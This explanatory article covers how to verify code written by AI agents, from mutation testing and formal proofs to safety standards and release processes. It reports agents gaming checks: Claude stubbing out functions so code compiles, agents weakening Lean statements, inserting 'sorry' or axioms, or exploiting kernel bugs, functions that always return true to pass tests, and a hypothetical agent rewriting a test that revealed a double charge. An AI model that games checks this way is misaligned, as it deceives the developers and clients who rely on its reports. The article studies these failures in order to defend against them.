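Mutation analysis measures how well a test suite detects changes to the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant counts as killed if at least one test fails on it.

Take the example test for `pay`, which pays twice with the same key and checks that the bank has recorded one charge. Here are five mutants:

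| Change | Does the test fail? |
|---|---|
| `> 0` becomes `>= 0` | Yes. The first payment tries to return a receipt that doesn't exist. |
| The tool removes the `save_receipt` line | Yes. The retry charges the client again. |
| `amount` becomes `amount + 1` in the call to the bank | No. The test counts the charges but ignores their size. |
| The last line returns nothing | No. The test ignores the reply. |
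| `> 0` becomes `!= 0` | No. A list can't contain fewer than zero receipts, so the program behaves exactly as before. |

The last one is an equivalent mutant. No test could ever kill it, so it shouldn't count against the suite:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 ÷ (5 − 1) = 50%

The two real survivors show that the test should also check the amount and the reply. Adding those checks raises the score to 100%. Line coverage was already 100%, because the original test runs every line of the function.

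No tool can identify every equivalent mutant automatically, so somebody may have to examine the survivors by hand. Mutation testing can also take a lot of computing time. If the 600 tests take two minutes and the tool makes 5,000 mutants, running every test on every mutant would take about a week on one computer. In practice it takes less, because a tool can stop testing a mutant at the first failure and skip the tests that never reach the changed line.

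Meta uses mutation testing to guide a model that writes tests. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how the company's Automated Compliance Hardening system gives the model mutation scores as feedback instead of coverage. A surviving mutant is a more useful target than a line no test has run, because a test has to check the program's behavior to kill a mutant, not just run the code.

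#### What a high score leaves out

The improved test kills every mutant in the table that it could kill, but `pay` still charges twice when the bank's reply gets lost. Mutation changes existing code, so mutants poorly represent bugs caused by a step the builder forgot.

A test that expects the wrong result can raise the mutation score. A mutation tool might well change `>=` to `>` in the faulty late-fee function, which would correct it. The builder's test wrongly expects a fee on day 30, so it would fail on that mutant and count as killing it. Mutation testing uses the current program as its baseline, so the score measures whether the tests detect a change, regardless of whether that change introduces a bug or fixes one.

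Hamidi and colleagues measured how much this matters on their collection of hard faults in model-written code. For each fault, they picked random tests from a model-written pool and kept only those that raised the suite's score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They did this separately for line coverage, branch coverage (the share of yes-or-no decisions that the tests take both ways) and the mutation score.

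| Goal when choosing tests | Faults that caused a wrong output |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

The tests flagged very few of these wrong outputs, whatever their goal. On one set of exercises, the suites chosen for their mutation score triggered wrong outputs from 39% of GPT-5-mini's faults but flagged none of those outputs as wrong.

Comparisons like this need to account for the number of tests. A bigger suite tends to have higher coverage and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes controlled for suite size in a 2014 study and stated their finding in the title, "Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness". Hamidi and colleagues similarly found that, for model-written code, choosing tests by coverage or mutation score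 was only slightly better than choosing the same number at random.

They also suspect that mutants are more like people's mistakes than models' mistakes. In earlier research, tests that caught artificial faults also tended to catch human programmers' faults, but that correlation didn't seem to hold here. The scores may be more informative about easier faults. A low mutation score gives a client good reason to distrust the 600 tests, but a high one is weak evidence that their expected values are right.

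### Check the code without running it

Static analysis tools check the text of a program for problems. The simplest one is the compiler, which rejects programs that break the language's rules. Others look for known dangerous patterns, such as inserting text from an untrusted user into a database command.

Unlike tests, these tools can cover every path through the code, including ones nobody would think to try. Sumner chose Rust for this reason. Many of Bun's earlier crashes came from using memory after releasing it or releasing it twice, and the Rust compiler rejects both in ordinary code. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in sections marked `unsafe`, which make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

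The guarantee covers how the code uses memory, not whether it behaves correctly. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the parts of Bun compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which would have compiled but done nothing. Sumner noticed this, along with suspiciously long comments justifying the workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any change that needed a paragraph to justify it.

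Bun has also had 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge. Sumner reports that the team dealt with the findings, but not how many there were or how many weaknesses the reviews missed, so it's hard to tell how much the reviews add.

A general-purpose tool wouldn't flag `pay`, because charging a bank account twice doesn't break any rule of Python. But a tester could add a rule that every call to `bank.charge` must include the idempotency key, so that the bank can recognise a retry even if its first reply got lost. The tool would then flag the faulty line, and the same mistake anywhere else in the program, without simulating a bank or lost replies. The tester has to know enough about payments to write the rule, and the bank has to support such keys.

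### What is lost if the builder also chooses the rules

If the builder also writes the properties for property-based testing, it may write a wrong one, and running 10,000 cases against that property won't correct it.

In Sion and April's experiment, one seeded fault tied the idempotency key to the login session instead of the user. A builder that misread the specification this way would probably write the property as "each key leads to at most one charge per session". The service would always satisfy that property, even when a client logged in again and was charged twice. The test would pass with or without the fault, so its likelihood ratio for this fault would be 1, however many cases it generated.

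The generator has the same weakness, because a builder that didn't account for lost replies when it wrote `pay` will probably also leave them out of the list of steps to try.

Models can also write rules that are useless or false. According to the survey of security testing, Vikram and colleagues found that the properties models wrote were often trivial, such as requiring only that a function return the right type of value, or didn't hold for the function. Newer agents do better because they run their tests and investigate the failures, but they still make mistakes. Naziri and colleagues write that Agentic-PBT, in its original evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1, reported 984 likely bugs in Python packages. Its creators examined 50 of the more promising ones and judged 28 to be real.

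The opposite mistake, dismissing a real bug as a false alarm, is worse for the client. Agentic-PBT revises a test when it classifies a failure as a false alarm. If a test showed a second charge after a timeout, the agent that wrote `pay` might wrongly conclude that the first payment had failed and the second was legitimate. It would then change the test, and the client would never hear about the failure.

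The source of the rules also matters. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation. This worked because the programs were established and the model testing them hadn't written their documentation. The invoicing service's README can't be used the same way, because the builder wrote it.

A sensible division of labour is for the developer or the client to write the rules in ordinary sentences and let a model turn them into generators and checks. For payments, a short list would go a long way:

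- The bank records at most one charge for each user and key.
- Every payment that the service reports as successful has exactly one charge, for the amount requested.
- Reusing a key with a different amount produces an error and no charge.
- All of this still holds if the bank's reply gets lost, the client logs in again or two requests arrive together.

The client can read four sentences much faster than 600 tests, and will notice if a sentence is wrong. They still need to know whether the model turned the sentences into working checks. A simple way to find out is to remove the `save_receipt` line from a copy of the program and run the property tests on it. If the tests pass, they aren't checking the first rule.

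## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

Property-based tests check a rule on a sample of inputs, while formal verification proves that a program obeys the rule for every valid input. Dijkstra recommended such proofs, but they used to take so much expert work that few projects had them. Models can now write many of them.

### How a proof about a program works

The programmer first writes down, in a formal language, what must be true at certain points:

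- A precondition must hold when a function starts. For example, the amount of a payment is positive.
- A postcondition must hold when the function finishes. For example, the bank has exactly one charge for that amount.
- A loop invariant must hold before and after every pass through a loop.

A verification tool turns these conditions and the code into logical statements. If all the statements are true, the program meets its specification. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) divide these tools into two families. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver tries to prove the statements. In Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof step by step, which takes more work but can prove statements that a solver can't.

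Feng and colleagues use a tool that combines the two. For a short function that checks whether a number is not prime, the tool produced 15 statements and proved 14 automatically. The remaining one needed a written proof because it depends on a fact about prime numbers and square roots.

In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Dafny and Verus have no such kernel, so their users have to trust the much larger solver.

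### A sorting program that returns nothing

This Dafny program claims to sort a list of whole numbers:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires that no item in the output be greater than a later one. The program always returns an empty list, which has no items to compare, so the proof succeeds.

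Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't be enough, because the program could return a list of zeros. The output has to contain the same items, each the same number of times:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this second postcondition, Dafny rejects the program. A correct one could take the items of `a` one at a time and insert each into its proper place in `b`. Its loop invariant is that after i passes, `b` is in order and contains exactly the first i items of `a`. The proof has three parts:

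1. Before the first pass, i is 0 and `b` is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it still holds after the program inserts the next item in its proper place.
3. After the last pass, i is the length of `a`, so `b` contains all the items in order.

Published specifications contain similar mistakes. Feng and colleagues found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. They recommend testing a specification before proving anything about it. Given an input with a known answer, their tool checks that the specification accepts that answer, then searches for a wrong answer that the specification also accepts. For the input [3, 1, 2] and the first version of the sorting specification, such a search could find the empty list. The search is less useful when an input has several right answers.

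### Who has to be trusted?

A client has to trust whoever chose a test's expected values, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, because the checker should reject a bad proof even if the builder was careless or dishonest.

The builder could still cheat. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to do this in Lean. An agent can weaken the statement it has to prove, leave a gap marked `sorry`, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The paper's system fixes the statement in advance, and a separate program checks the finished file for gaps and unapproved axioms.

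Agents do try to cheat. GPT-5.5 was the best agent on *Vero*, a benchmark of whole software projects (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), but the grader rejected its work as cheating for 14% of the specifications it failed to prove.

Once these precautions are in place, the client has to trust other things instead:

| What the client trusts | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The specification | The proof is about the wrong behaviour. |
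| The checker | It may accept a false proof. |
| The translator or compiler | The program that runs may differ from the one in the proof. |
| The runtime and libraries | Verified code may call something faulty. |
| The unverified parts | They can fail whatever the proof shows about the rest. |

### Faults found around verified software

People have found faults in every one of these layers. In 2026, ten agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged could also satisfy this theorem, although the project has other proofs about the compression format.

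The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't know that the code was verified. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere:

- The runtime failed. When a Lean program reserves memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The program then reads a file into a space of 23 bytes and can overwrite whatever comes after it.
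- The unverified archive parser failed. A 156-byte file can claim to contain several exabytes of data. The parser believed the claim, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the fuzzers mainly looked for memory faults, and Lean prevents most of those even in code without proofs. The result is weaker evidence that the library never produces wrong output.

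Unverified code also caused most of the trouble in HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026) reviews nine years of the library in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found faults in the unverified C code. The library has only 1,800 lines of it, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

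Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. A mistake there doesn't necessarily make the program wrong, but it removes the guarantee. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also reports gaps in the tool that translates the Rust code into the form used for the proofs.

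Compiled code can also behave differently from its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the two results together "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so this was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

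The kernel itself has also had faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recounts that both the kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. According to Lean (2026), Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. A second checker still helps. Checkers that work out the relevant rule for themselves caught another kernel bug, described in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*.

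The Collatz proof was a deliberate exploit, and an honest mistake is unlikely to get past the kernel in the same way. But an agent that must produce a proof might look for kernel bugs to exploit. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

### When the model writes its own specification

Checkers and runtimes get better as people report bugs in them, but every new program needs its own specification. If the builder writes it, the builder may leave out a requirement and then prove that the program meets all the others.

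*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 400 short problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a requirement in ordinary language and the function's name, inputs and output type. It first writes a formal specification, which then stays fixed, and then writes the program and any annotations the proof needs.

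The researchers score the two halves separately. They wrote a list of obligations for each problem, which the model never sees. An automatic procedure checks whether the model's specification covers each one:

coverage = obligations covered ÷ all obligations

A postcondition covers an obligation if it logically implies that obligation. For preconditions, the obligation must imply the precondition instead, so that a model gets no credit for excluding valid inputs. Otherwise, a builder could "prove" that the invoicing service never charges twice by assuming the bank's replies never get lost.

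The second score is whether the verifier accepts the program against the model's own specification. A problem counts as a joint success only if the verifier accepts the program and coverage is 100%.

In one Python problem, the function had to return x if a flag was true and y if it was false. Claude Sonnet 5's specification covered only the true case, so its coverage was 50%. A function that always returned x would have satisfied that specification.

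Across four models, the verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% were joint successes, so about 38% of the verified programs had a specification that left something out. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest joint success rate, at 60.3%. This rose to 65.5% when the researchers had it list the requirements before formalising them and repair its code using the verifier's error messages.

Repairing the code helps much less if the specification is poor. After repairs, 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's C programs verified, up from 34, but joint successes rose only from 8 to 11. More complete specifications can also be harder to prove. When Kimi-K2.7-Code listed the requirements first, its average coverage in Rust rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. A builder judged only on whether its programs verify would do better with weaker specifications.

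Real projects have the same problem. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8's repairs passed the official tests on 85.0% of the problems. Other models then looked for inputs on which its repairs behaved differently from the official ones, and the repairs passed this check on only 58.2% of the problems.

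Having Claude write and verify its own specification barely changed how many problems it solved, as judged by the official tests. Giving it a correct specification raised the share solved to about 95%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the share to 88.2%. The model that wrote the supplied specifications had also seen the official repairs and the hidden tests, information a developer rarely has in advance, so it could settle points that the original bug reports left vague.

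Only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote from the bug reports passed an audit by other models. Most of those that failed covered just part of the behaviour that the repair had to change.

### How often can models produce a proof?

Models do better at proving when someone supplies the specification. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave eight agents Rust programs with human-written specifications and asked only for the proofs. Other benchmarks leave more of the work to the model, so their results aren't directly comparable.

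| Benchmark | The model receives | The model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | A program and its specification | The proof | 73.0% of 159 programs (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Ganguly and colleagues | A program and a statement about it | The proof | 52.7% of 2,000 statements (Claude Fable 5) |
| Ye and colleagues | The specifications for a whole project | The program and the proofs | 27 of 43 projects (GPT-5.5) |
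| Qian and colleagues | A requirement in ordinary language | The specification, program and proof | 65.5% of 400 problems (Claude Sonnet 5) |

Progress has been fast. On Li and Wang's programs, the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.8%. Ganguly and colleagues' system proved either the statement or its opposite for all 189 tasks in VERINA, while the best model in that benchmark's original study had proved 4.9%. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder set because the existing ones had become too easy. On that set, their system had 30 minutes for each statement, and some of the statements it left unproved may be false, since another model wrote them.

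Larger programs are still harder to prove correct. Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of Li and Wang's smaller programs but 50.0% of the larger ones. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, but left at least one unproved in 16 of the 43 projects. In the invoicing service, the unproved specification might be the one that rules out double charges.

Some of these proofs also apply only to a simplified version of the program. Li and Wang, for example, replace the computer's approximate decimal arithmetic with exact arithmetic. The late-fee function multiplies the amount by 0.05, which most computers store only approximately, so a proof of this kind wouldn't rule out a fee that is wrong by a cent.

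### Will proof become routine?

Writing proofs may have been the main obstacle, but it is quickly getting easier. Checking a proof takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. When an agent rewrites the payment code, the developer's six weeks of use provide little evidence about the new version. But the agent could write a new proof the same day, and the client would only have to read the rules. Bhargavan argues that even when a proof covers only part of the program, reviewers can concentrate on the rest. On this view, a payment service without proofs may soon seem as careless as one without tests does now.

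The main reply is that making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it much easier to decide what to prove, and many requirements are hard to state formally. No formula captures whether a freelancer can work out how to issue a refund. A programmer can state a limit on the number of steps a program takes, but response times also depend on the hardware and the network. Ordinary postconditions don't constrain speed. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one and then proved every specification.

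Existing tools also handle some kinds of behaviour better than others. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools and cost among the barriers to wider use. Ye and colleagues' benchmark leaves out programs that do several things at once, so it doesn't measure whether an agent could prove that two simultaneous payment requests lead to only one charge.

Outside services are harder still, because a proof about the invoicing service can only assume how the bank behaves. A proof that the service never charges twice might assume that the bank recognises every repeated key. If the bank forgets keys after 24 hours, a client who retries a payment the next day could pay twice, and the proof would still be valid. Ma and colleagues faced a similar problem with functions that their proofs didn't cover. They described each with an axiom, then tested the real function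 on many inputs to see whether the axiom held.

These objections limit what a proof can cover, but they don't make it less useful for rules that are easy to state. The rules on double charges and document access are good candidates because each takes a few sentences to describe. The client would still need to check those sentences and find out how the real bank treats an old key.

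## What would a professional engineering team require before release?

No team can apply every testing method to every program, so engineers usually require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Industries where faulty software can kill people had rules for this long before coding agents existed. Makers of ordinary software have more freedom, and they now disagree about whether a person needs to read the code that a model writes.

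### What do safety standards demand?

Aviation authorities judge airborne software mainly by DO-178C, a document from 2011. It assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as showing that the program's requirements follow from those of the whole aircraft. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives for each level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives how many the team must meet "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work.

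| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, about verification | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 43 | 33 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 41 | 21 |
| C | Discomfort, possible injuries or much more work for the crew | 62 | 34 | 8 |
| D | Slight discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 9 | 5 |
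| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another widely quoted set of counts of objectives that require independence is three lower at every level from A to D. In both sets, the need for independence falls much faster than the total number of objectives. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of level E.

The level also determines how much of the code the tests must exercise. At level C they must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome alone. Suppose the invoicing service accepts a payment only if the amount is positive and the key is new. Three tests would be enough for this decision, one where both conditions hold and one where each condition fails alone. Under DO-178C, tests should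 come from the requirements, even though a builder could easily write these three by reading its own code. Measuring coverage then shows which code the requirements-based tests missed.

Under DO-178C, the person who writes the tests for the detailed requirements must not be the one who wrote the code, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. Both can work for the same company and report to the same manager. For the broader requirements, one person can write both the code and the tests, because teams usually work out those requirements together. That reason doesn't apply to a lone developer using a model, since nobody else has discussed the requirements.

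IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is stricter about who judges whether a system is safe enough. An independent person is enough for the lowest of its four levels, while the highest requires an independent organisation. Between those levels, the choice of a person, a department or an organisation depends partly on how new and complex the system is.

The standard IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause: no injury, a minor injury, or a serious injury or death. Every class needs written requirements and tests of the whole system. The two higher classes also need an architecture and checks of the separate parts, and the highest needs a detailed design for each part. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software validation recommends independent review, especially for riskier products. The reviewers can be an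 outside firm or employees who didn't work on the design.

None of these standards was written for coding agents. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI covered devices that contain a model, rather than ordinary device software that a model wrote. A team must therefore work out how the existing rules apply when a model writes the code.

LDRA explains that independence should stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the program and its verification. A fresh session with the same model might not achieve this, because the model can misread a requirement the same way twice. A tool can replace an independent person, but the team may first have to qualify it, which means showing that it works reliably. This would be difficult for a language model that gives different answers to the same prompt. A cautious team would treat the developer who directs the builder as the author of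 the code and make somebody else responsible for the tests.

The standards rest partly on professional judgement. In a project that began in 2012, the FAA (the US aviation regulator) and NASA tried to write out the argument behind DO-178C. At level D, for example, developers have to show that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the requirements of the whole system, and can be traced back to them. DO-178C and its supporting documents don't explain why this is sufficient. The researchers found the same omission in many other places.

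Ribeiro and colleagues cite literature that links no major accident to the use of the DO-178 standards. Aircraft also have backup systems and trained crews, so this reassuring record doesn't show how much the standards contributed. DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to identify dangers. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so testing it against that specification wouldn't have revealed the danger.

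### Should a person read every change?

A person who reads the code may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as a line that writes passwords to a log. Reading the code also helps the team repair the service quickly when it breaks. And if the reviewer signs off on each change, everyone knows who accepted the risk.

The main objection is that agents write code faster than people can read it. Roy describes the Kitchen Loop, a system in which agents test and improve a product with little supervision. One of the two products in that account gained about 250,000 lines in five weeks, or roughly 7,000 lines a day. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 24 hours to read one day's code. A team that insists on reading everything must hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or skim.

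Careful reviewers also miss faults, as they did in Cloudflare's login library, and METR's maintainers rejected many changes that their own projects had already accepted. Approval is therefore fairly weak evidence unless the team knows what the reviewer checked.

Roy argues for treating the code as a black box and testing it so strictly that no one needs to read it. The tests must check the real outcome instead of the program's report of it. For the invoicing service, that means comparing the bank's list of charges before and after a payment.

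A team can also combine the two approaches by having a person read the code that moves money, grants access or deletes data, and relying on tests for the rest. Willison suggests another compromise, which is not to trust any feature until he has seen it running. This takes much less time than reading the code and would reveal a button that does nothing, but one successful demonstration reveals little about rare cases such as a lost reply from the bank.

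### How StrongDM releases code that nobody has read

StrongDM is a company whose AI team builds software for managing people's access to other services. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, sets out two of the team's rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it. Early on, McCarthy's agents took shortcuts to pass their tests, such as having a function always return "true". The team therefore moved to a different process:

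1. People describe what the software should do and which situations it must handle.
2. Agents write the code.
3. Simulated users work through scenarios, which are complete tasks such as requesting access to a document. The team often stores these outside the code, where the builder can't see or rewrite them.
4. A model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
5. The agents revise the software until the results are good enough.

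The measure of success is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

A required pass rate suits software whose output varies from run to run, but it treats all failures alike. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs pass, the rate is 99.9% whether the other ten contain spelling mistakes or double charges. A payment service would need a separate rule that blocks release after even one double charge.

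The scenarios run against copies that agents also built of outside services, including Slack and Google Drive. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, if the scenarios resemble real use and the judge detects every failure.

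The copies must also behave like the real services. If the real bank deletes old payment keys and the copy keeps them, the test will miss a double charge after a late retry. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), Jay Taylor, who built the copies, explains that they had to work with popular public software written for the real services. This is a sensible check because StrongDM's agents didn't write that software, but it covers only the behaviour that the software uses.

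Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, but was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the approach interests him much less at that price. The $1,000 covers all of the agents' work, so we can't tell from it how much the testing alone costs.

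McCarthy gives no figures for faults, security incidents or failed releases. The account shows that a team can work this way, but not how safe the results are compared with reviewed code.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that nobody at StrongDM reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the copy it ran against. This makes it hard to trace a failure to a responsible person. However, StrongDM says that people define the scenarios the software must handle. If a double charge got through because no scenario included a lost reply, somebody could answer for that omission, but only if the team had recorded who approved the list of scenarios.

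### How the Kitchen Loop checks its agents

The Kitchen Loop also has agents act as users, but it adds a formal acceptance test for each feature. The agent that built the feature writes a test card with exact commands and expected results. For retried payments, the card might be:

1. Start the service with a simulated bank.
2. Make the bank's next reply get lost.
3. Pay invoice 17 with key A. The service should report a timeout.
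4. Pay again with key A. The service should report "Paid".
5. List the bank's charges. There should be exactly one.
6. Try to pay a negative amount. The service should refuse.

A different agent then follows the card on a clean copy of the project. It can't see the code changes or the builder's conversation, and it must not edit the program. Roy gives this job to the weakest available model, because a strong one might work around a missing instruction that would stop a real user. Afterwards, an automatic comparison of the files shows whether the agent changed anything.

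This would catch a feature that has never run from start to finish. But the builder still chooses the steps and the expected results, so a builder that forgot about lost replies would probably leave step 2 off the card.

Roy also has three models from different companies review code, and tests some of the automatic checks with deliberately bad inputs. On one product, the checks caught only 33% of one group of moderately deceptive inputs for more than 70 rounds. Asking several models to judge the output gave inconsistent results. Fixed rules for the known problems raised the rate to 100%, where it stayed for at least 40 more rounds. The rules might still miss a new kind of problem, but this result is a good reason to test a model that judges other agents' work before relying on it.

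Over about seven weeks, the loop merged 1,094 changes into two cryptocurrency trading products. Roy puts the cost at about $350 a month, or $0.38 per change, which covers subscriptions and computing but not people's time. The products' automatic tests found no regressions.

In one of the products, the agents found no bugs for 16 rounds in a row. Several serious bugs turned up in later rounds, including made-up addresses for a trading service. Some may have entered the code after those 16 rounds, but others may have been there all along. Roy acknowledges that software with no detected regressions can still have faults. The agents' work was also not compared with that of a team that read every change.

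### What do teams do now?

Published figures on human review look contradictory. Roy cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made and 75% read every line. Developers were more likely to watch what the program did when the task was unfamiliar. But Roy also cites a finding that 90.6% of pull requests written by agents received no human review.

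These figures could all be right. A developer may read an agent's code before submitting it and leave no review on the public record. Some pull requests also come from small projects with nobody else to review them. But the figures are second-hand, and Roy elsewhere reported percentages of passages from blog posts as percentages of people. The figures are too uncertain to show what most professionals do.

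Company surveys are less reassuring. Only 30% of development teams have full governance of AI coding, according to *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026). About a third of security leaders still rely on manual code review before launch, according to a survey apparently linked to the vendor Salt Security and covered in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) cites a study that found verification hasn't kept pace.

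"Governance" and "manual review" are vague terms. Engineers may ignore a written policy or work carefully without one. A team that wants to know how it compares with others should measure something more specific, such as the share of releases in which someone other than the developer tested the payment code.

*AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year, and their code passed its security tests only 56% of the time. Veracode sells code testing, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also covers a wide range of models and may not apply to the one a team uses. But it suggests that a team should test for security problems separately, even if the program appears to work.

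### Deciding on the evidence before writing the code

Sion and April propose that the team agree in advance on what would justify a release and record it in a Verification Contract. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims a test could disprove, and the evidence each guarantee needs. A model can draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before the builder starts, so the builder can't lower the standard to match the code it has written.

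Here is an invented contract for the invoicing service:

| Requirement | Guarantees | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Late fees | An invoice paid on day 30 has no fee. One paid on day 31 has a 5% fee. | Tests for days 29 to 32, with expected fees that the developer has worked out by hand |
| Payments | The bank records at most one charge for each user and key. Every payment reported as successful has exactly one charge, for the right amount. | No violation in 10,000 generated sequences that include lost replies, new logins and simultaneous requests |
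| Documents | Only the owner, and people the owner has authorised, can read a document by link, search or export. | Tests of every route, which must fail if anyone removes a permission check |
| Backups | After a crash, the developer can restore everything except the last day's data. | One complete restoration on an empty machine |

The contract also lists open questions. The verifier might ask whether an administrator may read every document and how long the bank stores a key. The developer has to answer the first question and can ask the bank the second. If nobody answers them, the builder will probably choose an answer without telling anyone.

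Writing down why the evidence is enough would help, and DO-178C often leaves this out. For payments, 10,000 test sequences without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, for sequences like those tested. A developer who thinks that rate is too high can ask for more sequences before any code is written, when nobody is in a hurry to release it.

The verifier reports the results in what Sion and April call an assurance report. A first report might look like this:

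| Requirement | Status | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Late fees | Verified | All four tests passed. |
| Payments | Violated | Two requests with key A arrived together, and the bank recorded two charges. |
| Documents | Partially verified | Links and search passed, but the verifier has not tested exports. |
| Backups | Not verified | Nobody has tried to restore the service. |

The verifier would recommend blocking the release. It would send the builder the two requests and the resulting charges, but not the test or a suggested fix. After the repair, the verifier would repeat every check, since a change to the payment code could easily break something else.

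Suppose everything except the backups then passes. The developer could try restoring from a backup, or release the service anyway and accept the risk. In either case, the report should record who decided and which version of the code they approved. This would address part of Stanford Law School's concern about responsibility, even if nobody had read every line of the code.

Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because nobody knows how to combine different kinds of evidence into one number. A simple average would count the late fee as much as the double charge. Separate statuses also prevent a high total from hiding a gap. "Not verified" means that nobody knows whether the backups work.

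Reading the contract takes less time than reading the code, because its length depends on the number of requirements and risks. But people can approve a contract without noticing what it leaves out. If nobody had remembered the accountant, the report could have marked a service as verified even though it locked the accountant out. Sion and April's experiment tested independent verifiers, not contracts or reports, so it is still unclear whether these documents improve release decisions.

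### Releasing the service in stages

Some faults will appear only in real use. A staged release limits the harm by giving a new version to a few users first. If the service handles 100,000 payments a month and a new version charges twice for one payment in 1,000, releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 100 double charges a month.

| Share of users with the new version | Payments in a month | Double charges expected | Chance of at least one |
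|---|---|---|---|
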